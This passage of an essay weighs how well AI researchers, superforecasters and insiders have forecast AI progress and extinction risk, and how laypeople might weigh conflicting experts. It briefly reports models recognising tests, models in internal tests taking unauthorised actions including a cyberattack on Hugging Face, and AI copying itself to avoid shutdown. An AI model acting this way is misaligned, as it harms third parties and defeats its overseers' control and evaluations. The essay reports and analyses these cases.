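1 − 2^(−3/27) ≈ 7%.

Events with a 7% chance do happen, and anyone who searches 39 forecasts for an embarrassing one will probably find it. Comparing the answer with the same survey's 2047 date for HLMI is more revealing. As a group, the researchers expected machines to outdo people at every task three years before a machine solved a famous open problem. This isn't quite a contradiction, because people had not solved those problems either. But it suggests that the researchers expected deep mathematics to be one of the last things AI mastered, and they were wrong about that.

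Other forecasters did not expect it either. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help solve one (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). That wording covers a solution reached with Alpöge's guidance. The experts put the chance at 20% by 2030 (Bazir, *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*). It happened about fourteen months after they answered.

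On the public forecasting site Metaculus, where most users are generalists, the median answer to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. To count, the AI had to work independently and a journal had to publish the result. That date is earlier than 2050, but only 17 people had answered, and they did so at least a year after the researchers, when there was more progress to go on.

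### Experts against superforecasters

Comparisons like these are awkward because the groups answered different questions at different times. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and experts answered the same questions between June and October 2022. The experts among the 169 participants specialized in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

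*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament designed to test whether people who disagreed could persuade one another. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others from their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

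By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
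| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. These outcomes largely have the same cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so it is safer to treat them as closer to a single surprise, which favours the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would favour them by about 65 to 1, but that would require the outcomes to be independent.

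The experts did badly too. On average, they put three-quarters of their probability on outcomes that did not happen. For the Olympiad, the experts' forecast of 8.6% gave them a Brier score of 1.67, and the superforecasters' 2.3% gave them 1.91, where 2 is the worst possible score.

The advantage also disappears when questions on other subjects are included. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. On green technology, the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000.

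In both AI and green technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. Part of their advantage on AI may come from general optimism about technology in their own field rather than from knowing more about language models. Four related questions aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. There were also few AI specialists. Grace and colleagues report that only 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks combined answered the tournament's question about extinction.

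The organisers also questioned a sample of educated members of the public, who did far worse. Their typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. This resembles what Tetlock found among political experts. Individual experts and superforecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

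### Which way the errors ran

Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, LEAP, has too. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast by scoring 33% on one set of the problems.

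Metaculus users made a similar error. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, they underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated how much computing power AI would use and how many papers researchers would publish. Their forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI were still somewhat better than always saying 50%. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* gives their combined Brier score on these questions as 0.207, where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

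Earlier experts had erred in the other direction, predicting advances too early. *Timeline of AI timelines* includes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. But anyone who concluded from these failures that AI experts exaggerate, and added a few years to the forecasts made in 2022, would have made those forecasts less accurate.

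### Shane Legg's date

Shane Legg of DeepMind made an early forecast that now looks remarkable. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged. His most likely year was 2025 and the mean of his distribution was 2028, which together imply even odds by about 2027. At the time, most people who had thought about the question expected AGI much later, and many did not expect it at all.

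It is too early to call this forecast correct, since even Legg's latest forecast puts AGI in the future. Even if AGI does arrive next year, one well-known researcher's having picked the right date would prove little, because we would be choosing him after seeing the result.

Armstrong and Sotala's figures show how easily this can mislead. In their database, 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. If people have always made predictions like that, then whenever AGI arrives, about a third of those who made predictions roughly twenty years earlier will seem to have known when it was coming. Legg has said that Kurzweil's arguments about the growth of computing power shaped his own view. Hans Moravec also used trends in computing power when he predicted human-level machines by 2010, and people would now be citing him if AGI had arrived that year.

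Legg kept the same date for AGI for years, while the usual forecaster keeps putting it about twenty years away. He also published a full probability distribution, which other people could check. For both reasons, he is more worth listening to than someone who named a year once. To find out how much more, we would have to choose forecasters before the events and score everything they predict, as the Good Judgment Project did with its superforecasters.

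Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, scored his own forecasts in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). He gave himself a Brier score of 0.22, which he called slightly better than chance but not great. He was most accurate in areas he knew well and where he could extend a numerical trend, and less accurate when he relied on conversations with a few optimistic experts. This is only one person's record for one year, but he reported his misses along with his successes, which we rarely see from people famous for a single prediction.

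### What insiders know

The surveys may underestimate AI researchers because they mostly reached people outside the leading companies. Grace's team collected its 2022 answers between 12 June and 3 August. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August and released it the following March, so a few people at the company knew about a large advance months before almost everyone else in the field. Insiders also know how much computing power their company has ordered and which experiments have failed. Levermore notes that laboratories may have privately reached some of his 22 missing milestones.

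This kind of knowledge gives insiders a lead of several months, perhaps a year, which should help them predict the next model's test scores. It helps less with predicting an event twenty years away, which depends on ideas nobody has had yet and on how much investors will still be willing to spend.

Daniel Kokotajlo moved his forecast for AGI earlier after joining OpenAI. In a comment that Alexander quotes, he says that the new job contributed, but that the main reason was that he "sat down and tried to build models" of the question, which an outsider could also have done. In April 2022, Google published results for a language model called PaLM that confirmed existing scaling laws, and Metaculus users moved their estimates for general AI much earlier. A few months later, the researchers in Grace's survey gave almost the same date for HLMI as researchers had given in 2016.

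That doesn't make the Metaculus users better forecasters. They paid closer attention to published results than most surveyed researchers did, but they also changed their forecasts when little had happened. Their date for one version of general AI started at 2055, dropped to 2033 after GPT-3, then rose by about fifteen years for no clear reason before it fell again.

Company insiders may be the best-informed forecasters, but nobody can show that yet because there is no published, scored record of forecasts by a representative group of them.

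### From next year to the next decade

Even a good record on short-range forecasts might not be much evidence that someone can predict when AGI will arrive, because it shows only that they know how fast AI is improving. Someone could predict every benchmark score for the next two years and still not know how much more AI has to improve to reach AGI.

The tournament's organisers divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with these estimates. Short-range skill may still be useful over longer periods, since nobody knows yet which of the long-range estimates are right. But we cannot settle the long-range disagreement by siding with the people who did best in the short range, because they disagree with one another too. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*,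 a proposal for a new kind of tournament, gives the same problem as its reason for trying new methods, since debates about the long term stall when nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

Some failed short-range forecasts do bear on long-range ones, though. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 because she thinks machines are nowhere near serious mathematical reasoning should move her date earlier after the Olympiad result and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. She would have less reason to move it if she had chosen 2080 because robots are clumsy. Most surveys record the date without the reason, so we can't tell whose reasons the events of 2025 and 2026 have refuted.

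The tournament also included a question closer to AGI itself, which the organisers will score in 2030. They asked whether Nick Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If Bostrom says yes, the experts will again have been closer, but they will again have put most of their probability on the wrong answer.

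## Does knowing how to build AI give authority on its dangers?

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the AI researchers in Grace's surveys brought their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) forward by 13 years, but they hardly changed their minds about the danger. The median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in both surveys, as it had been in 2016, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers evidently learned more from ChatGPT and GPT-4 about when such machines would come than about what the machines would do.

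### Five percent or ten

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about the danger in four ways. Almost all respondents split 100% probability among five long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Each person then answered one of three more direct questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| What respondents estimated | People | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
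|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an extremely bad effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The last answer is inconsistent with the second. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could destroy humanity, since a person might also use it to design a weapon. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction through AI in general, yet its median was twice as high, as it had been in 2022. Different people answered the two questions, as with the dates for tasks and occupations, and the gap probably comes from the wording. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to picture, and people tend to judge things more likely when they can picture them.

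Even so, wording affected these answers less than it affected the dates for AGI. That may be because people say 5% to mean "unlikely, but not negligible", which is a simpler explanation than researchers knowing the risk better than the timing. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who saw examples of very unlikely events gave answers almost a million times lower than those who did not. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but Grace's team did not test this. Their survey is good evidence that most researchers don't dismiss the danger, but it is little help in deciding whether the chance is 0.5%, 5% or 20%.

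Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance. More than half of those asked thought people's concerns about AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

Individual researchers disagree far more than the medians suggest. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Hinton's estimate of extinction as 10 to 20%. It also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which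 is much vaguer than extinction.

### Experts and superforecasters

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues list the medians, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Group | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Experts on AI | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.0–4.0% |
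| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' estimate was eight times the superforecasters'. But experts on nuclear weapons and disease, most of whom presumably have never trained a neural network, gave almost the same answer as the AI experts, and the highest median came from people who study existential risks of all kinds. The AI experts didn't stand out from the other experts, though one would expect them to if building AI gave special insight into the danger. Ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members have worried about AI for years, may help explain the experts' answers. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

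According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, months of argument did little to change either side's long-term estimates.

### Eight weeks with the other side

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with far fewer people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration" between 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

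For eight weeks the participants read, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that would, for at least a million years, keep the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change somebody's estimate.

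The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that fall was due to the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. The institute had picked participants because they disagreed, so neither 20% nor 0.12% is a typical expert's view, and the study is more useful for finding out why people disagree.

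The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Their disagreement was also not mainly about the next few years. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

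That seems very little for such an important discovery, but it follows from how probabilities work. A forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of what she would believe after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned forecaster at 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

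The event would greatly reassure her, but she doesn't expect it, and if it didn't happen she would be slightly more worried than before. The example sceptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.4% or 0.4%, depending on the answer. No combination of these answers would bring the two forecasters' estimates close together.

Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the two groups gave similar chances (40% and 30%) to a wider set of disasters that included a halving of the population and widespread misery. Part of their disagreement about risk by 2100 is therefore about how long people would stay in charge once powerful AI exists.

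Rosenberg and colleagues traced the rest to how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Suppose that a catastrophe by 2100 requires the pessimistic answer on all four points, including the one about timing. Someone who gives each a 67% chance, assuming the earlier ones have gone badly, arrives at

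0.67⁴ ≈ 20%.

Someone who gives each of the four points a 19% chance gets 0.19⁴, or about 0.13%. Neither person is close to certain about any single point, yet their conclusions differ by a factor of about 150.

As with Bengio's four statements, knowledge of AI helps with only some of these points. The two groups also started from different general beliefs. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

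### Do people worry because they know more?

Some people who work on AI safety think most AI researchers have never learned the arguments. To test this, Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of them were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

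About 63% of Field's respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the theory that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

People who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But he also found that 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people were concerned without knowing the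 technical terms.

The link was also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The handful of safety researchers may have produced much of this correlation. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

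In Grace's much larger survey, too, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher odds of an extremely bad outcome. There are at least three possible explanations. People may learn the arguments and find that they are good. Or people who are already worried may be the ones who read safety papers and take jobs in the field, while those who find the first paper silly stop reading. Or people who work and socialise together may pick up one another's fears.

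If learning were the main explanation, teaching people the arguments should make them more worried. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, including an excerpt from Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. The texts made little difference to what people believed. A few minutes of reading can't replace years of study, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on the subject and raised their estimate of the risk by only 0.02 percentage points. They may have been unusually hard to persuade, since the institute had recruited them as sceptics. Still, both results count against the idea that researchers would become alarmed if they knew the arguments.

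There is also some evidence of social influence. For both groups in the collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly reasonable, because people whose judgment you trust have probably learned something if they change their minds. But it also means that the views of a hundred worried colleagues should count as fewer than a hundred independent judgments.

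Selection and shared culture affect the sceptics as well. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense is more likely to take a job making AI more powerful, and will then have colleagues who agree. Climatologists could answer the same suspicion by pointing to their track record, but AI risk researchers don't have one yet.

### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026, three Anthropic researchers publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. Jacob Coxon had spent about three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. When he resigned, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that many senior people sound calmer in the press than they do in private.

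Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence aligned, meaning reliably faithful to human intentions. He considers current models low-risk, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

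His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Grace's team had found that seniority made little difference among AI researchers in general. If Marks is right about the companies, their senior staff may be reacting to things only they can see. But the companies may also be promoting people who already believe superintelligence is coming.

Axios argues that it would be reckless to ignore insiders, since they see unreleased models, but admits that outsiders cannot check such vague warnings. Coxon told another Axios reporter, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that models now recognise when someone is testing them and think about it, which was science fiction not long ago. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that during internal tests, models at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised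 actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Staff who investigated these failures know more about them than someone who read a news story.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies' claims, thinks extinction by 2030 is a fantasy. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) still defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts him as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. He doesn't give the same weight to Coxon's prediction about the human species, because working at the companies doesn't make Coxon an expert on that.

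Coxon seems to be a careful witness. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure. An example of such a compromise would have helped his case. He couldn't have seen how a superintelligence behaves while he was there, because the company doesn't have one.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, also trusts insiders more on AI's capabilities than on its dangers. He says they have been "right again and again" about what AI would be able to do, and better at predicting it than he was. But he thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons seriously. In his experience, many people at the leading companies work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgment. His praise for their forecasts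 is an impression rather than a scored record, but it agrees with the tournament's results on short-range AI questions.

Nolan points out that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% that researchers gave in 2022 when asked about losing control of AI. Those researchers had no deadline, however, and Hubinger was talking about the next ten years. If we leave aside disasters caused by weaker systems,

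P(extinction within ten years) = P(superintelligence within ten years) × P(it kills everyone in that time, if it comes).

Hubinger's 10% combines the chance of superintelligence with the chance that it then kills everyone. Those could be 80% and 12.5%, or 20% and 50%, so we can't tell from the total whether he is unusually confident that superintelligence is near or unusually pessimistic about what it would do. His position at Anthropic gives him some authority on the first question. He has studied the second for longer than most people, but like everyone else he has no record of successful predictions about it.

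### Who gains from a warning?

Critics told Axios that the companies exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Many people read Hubinger's post as marketing, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The science writer Philip Ball says in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November.

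But a company that tells people its product may kill them also gives governments a reason to stop it. The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety released a statement criticising Anthropic for taking such risks, and more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. Most employees who own shares would lose money if a government halted their work, yet in July more than 1,300 staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still owns a stake in OpenAI.

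People outside the companies have interests too. Safety researchers' jobs and reputations depend partly on other people taking the danger seriously. The investor Marc Andreessen has called the pessimists naive ideologues or self-interested opportunists, but he makes money from AI and would lose from strict regulation. Almost everyone in the debate has something to gain, so we can't tell who is right from motives alone. Motives matter more, though, when outsiders can't check a claim, as with an estimate of the risk of extinction.

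### Newport's reply

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, says the insiders are wrong about which systems are dangerous. He explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out and records the result. Millions of programmers use such agents without serious trouble. In his account, the agents that attacked other companies had hacking tools, a model without its usual safeguards and few limits on their actions, and they ran unsupervised for days. Newport thinks the companies that build agents like these could stop with almost no loss of revenue.

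Newport goes further in a second essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, and says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. He writes that nobody knows how to build it or whether it is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. The companies expect their models to design better models, which Newport dismisses as an idea that futurists have been repeating since the 1960s. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", caused by companies that are reckless because they believe they are racing to build superintelligence.

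Newport answers a warning about risk with a claim about what is possible. If he is right, Hubinger's estimate for the next decade is far too high, however deadly a superintelligence would be. But even if nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, it doesn't follow that these companies can't build it. To conclude that, Newport would need to know which innovations are missing and how long they will take to find, and he has no better record of forecasting this than the people he criticises. Two months after his essays, a mathematician and a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof doesn't show that such models can improve themselves without limit, but it makes confident claims about their limits harder to believe.

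Lambert offers a more moderate version of the same objection. He expects AI to speed up AI research, but thinks progress will still depend on people to build the models and decide how to divide an organisation's resources. He also thinks AI will remain weak at intuition and creativity. He points out that researchers have not yet seen efficiency gains build on one another fast enough to cause an explosion. This is a claim about measurable progress, so AI researchers should be able to test it over the next few years.

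Newport's point about how people set up these systems is stronger. The attacks depended on people removing safeguards and leaving agents unsupervised, so they are weaker evidence that AI inevitably escapes control. One reader answered that the companies have to test such agents because competitors and criminals will build them anyway. That may justify the tests, but not running them without proper containment.

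Newport, Marcus and Lambert all have a good deal of technical knowledge about AI, as do Hubinger and Coxon, but the five disagree about its dangers.

### Whom governments ask, and whom else they could ask

Less than two weeks after the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat and that "we must take those warnings seriously". Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, use his response in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) as an example of policymakers deferring to AI experts. They analysed arguments about the future of AI instead of surveying officials, so their study explains what can go wrong when policymakers defer to experts but doesn't measure how often they do.

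Fisher and Severini accept that there are good reasons to listen to AI experts, since governments need the companies' cooperation to regulate AI and most of the public has a poor grasp of how it works. But they object that Guterres made a divided profession sound united, and they argue that the divisions are mostly not technical. In their view, people disagree about whether AGI will transform society because they disagree about whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating. Hinton has said that the difference between optimists and pessimists is one of temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed".

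Fisher and Severini deliberately leave aside whether AGI would be good or bad, so their argument addresses a question that comes before risk. It may go too far on that question, because how much further current methods can improve is partly a technical matter, as they acknowledge, and affects when AGI will arrive. Their case for a wider idea of expertise is stronger for catastrophe, which depends on many things that AI researchers don't study. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, separates the definitional, factual, causal and moral premises in arguments about AI risk. Training in machine learning helps with some of the factual and causal premises but gives no special authority on the moral ones.

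Several other disciplines bear on the remaining points. Computer-security specialists have spent decades containing hostile software. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* describes some who think the recent incidents call for tighter oversight, not panic. Biologists and public-health researchers know how hard it would be for a disease to kill everyone. Political scientists and historians have studied how governments respond to warnings and why rivals keep racing when both would prefer to stop. None of them is an expert on superintelligence either, but each knows more than a typical AI researcher about one part of the problem.

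Risk analysts can also help with how to express uncertainty. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* gives the example of a die that you have only partly seen. One side certainly has a star, two certainly don't, and you know nothing about the other three. How likely is a star? The evidence positively supports only 1/6, which analysts call Belief. But it rules out only two sides, so the chance could be as high as

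Plausibility(star) = 1 − Belief(no star) = 1 − 2/6 = 4/6.

CSET, a Georgetown research centre, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, not chance. An expert might have firm reasons for a 1% chance of catastrophe but be unable to rule out 30%. If a survey asks for a single number, two experts with the same evidence could reasonably answer 2% and 20%. Axios reports that people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears it as a safety engineer's estimate of the chance that a plane will crash. Some of the disagreement between experts may therefore be about how to express their uncertainty as a number.

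Mathematicians have begun to take an interest in AI safety too. Just after winning a Fields Medal in 2026, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on it, and he then founded an institute to give the subject a better theoretical foundation. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the institute's advisory panel because he didn't know how worried to be, not because he was an expert. He calculates that if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That is a good reason to try, but neither mathematicians nor AI researchers can yet measure whether a piece of work has reduced the risk that much.

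## How should a non-expert weigh conflicting judgements?

A layperson who wants to know how dangerous AI is will find that Hinton and LeCun disagree, and she can't spend ten years learning enough to judge between them. Goldman asks whether a novice can have good reasons to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert herself. He thinks she sometimes can, and calls his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

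### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things the novice could look at:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what people qualified to judge experts think of them, including their degrees and prizes
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Goldman argues that a novice who can't follow every technical argument can still notice when one expert answers each objection and the other never does. He treats this as an indirect sign of greater expertise. In 2016, for example, a novice could see that Etzioni had no real answer to Dafoe and Russell's objection that a danger is not harmless just because it is distant. That was a good reason to reject his inference, though it did not show that superintelligence is dangerous. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth answer may only show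 practice at debating. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week collaboration, each side could state the other's case well, so a spectator would have struggled to choose between them by watching who answered objections.

Credentials help even less. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award and still disagree about how dangerous AI is. A layperson can use credentials to exclude people who know nothing about AI, but not to choose among those who remain.

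An expert's interests are often easier to discover than anything else about them. Goldman cites an analysis of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader who knew only who had funded each study would have had good reason to discount the companies' results. Goldman lets interests decide between two experts only when one has a clear bias and the other doesn't, but in the AI debate almost everyone has something to gain.

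Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice can sometimes check answers she wasn't qualified to give, because some questions need an expert only for a time. Today only a specialist can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. The same is true of forecasts of AI progress. A layperson in 2016 couldn't have said when AI would write a good school essay, but she can now see that it does. She therefore has a mixed record to consult on timing. She has no such record for forecasts of extinction, and nobody would be left to check one that came true.

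*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) questions whether clues of this kind reliably lead novices to better-justified judgements. That seems too pessimistic about the timing of AGI but roughly right about its risks, where there are no track records and neither credentials nor interests distinguish the two sides. On risk, novices are left with the arguments, which are hard to judge, and the number of experts on each side, which they can easily count but also easily misinterpret.

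### Deferring to the experts

Gregory Lewis, who has worked on catastrophic biological risks, recommends a strong form of deference in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He thinks people should give their own view no more weight than the view of anyone equally well placed to judge the question, and much less weight than an expert's. A distillation of Lewis's essay gives the example of two people, equally good at identifying trees, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. One thinks there is a 30% chance that it is, and the other says 60%. An onlooker who knew nothing else would do best to say 45%. Lewis thinks the two people should say 45% as well, because the fact that an opinion is your own is not evidence that it is true.

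Lewis allows few exceptions. If someone thinks she has found a decisive argument that the experts missed, he says, they probably already know it. He also thinks anyone who dismisses the experts as biased should ask whether she is any less biased. Mavericks are occasionally right, but Lewis has not found anyone who bets against a consensus and wins more often than not. When the experts disagree, he advises having little confidence in any answer.

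Critics point out that this advice may undermine itself. If most specialists in the theory of knowledge reject strong deference, a person who defers to them must reject it too. Lewis makes an exception for the rule itself. This is awkward but not absurd, because many rules for forming beliefs cause problems when applied to themselves.

The main objection to deferring to experts is that they sometimes go wrong as a group and that outsiders can tell when. Lewis replies that his critics need both claims to be true, and that they should be able to show a record of successful bets against the experts. He examined the record of the rationalists, the online community around Yudkowsky, and saw "one big win (re. AI), yet little else". That exception matters here because it concerns AI. Someone who deferred to AI researchers in the summer of 2022 would have expected AI to take several years longer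 than it did to write simple Python programs. But it was clear only afterwards that this was a good time to disagree with the experts, and the community's success on AI's importance doesn't show that it is right about extinction.

Deference also works badly if everyone does it. One commenter on Lewis's essay simulated people taking turns to guess a cow's weight, each combining her own estimate with the average of the guesses so far. Individual guesses were generally most accurate when the crowd's average counted for about 78% of each guess. But the more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd's average approached the cow's true weight, because each person added less new information. The commenter had not published the simulation, and the percentage depends on its assumptions, but the conflict between individual and group accuracy is plausible.

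A related problem is double counting. Suppose three people, judging for themselves, would put a risk at 80%, 40% and 40%, an average of 53%. If the second person first moves halfway towards the first and reports 60%, an outsider who averages the three reports gets 60%. Lewis therefore suggests that people keep two numbers, one for their own judgement and one that takes account of everyone else's views, and that they usually publish the first.

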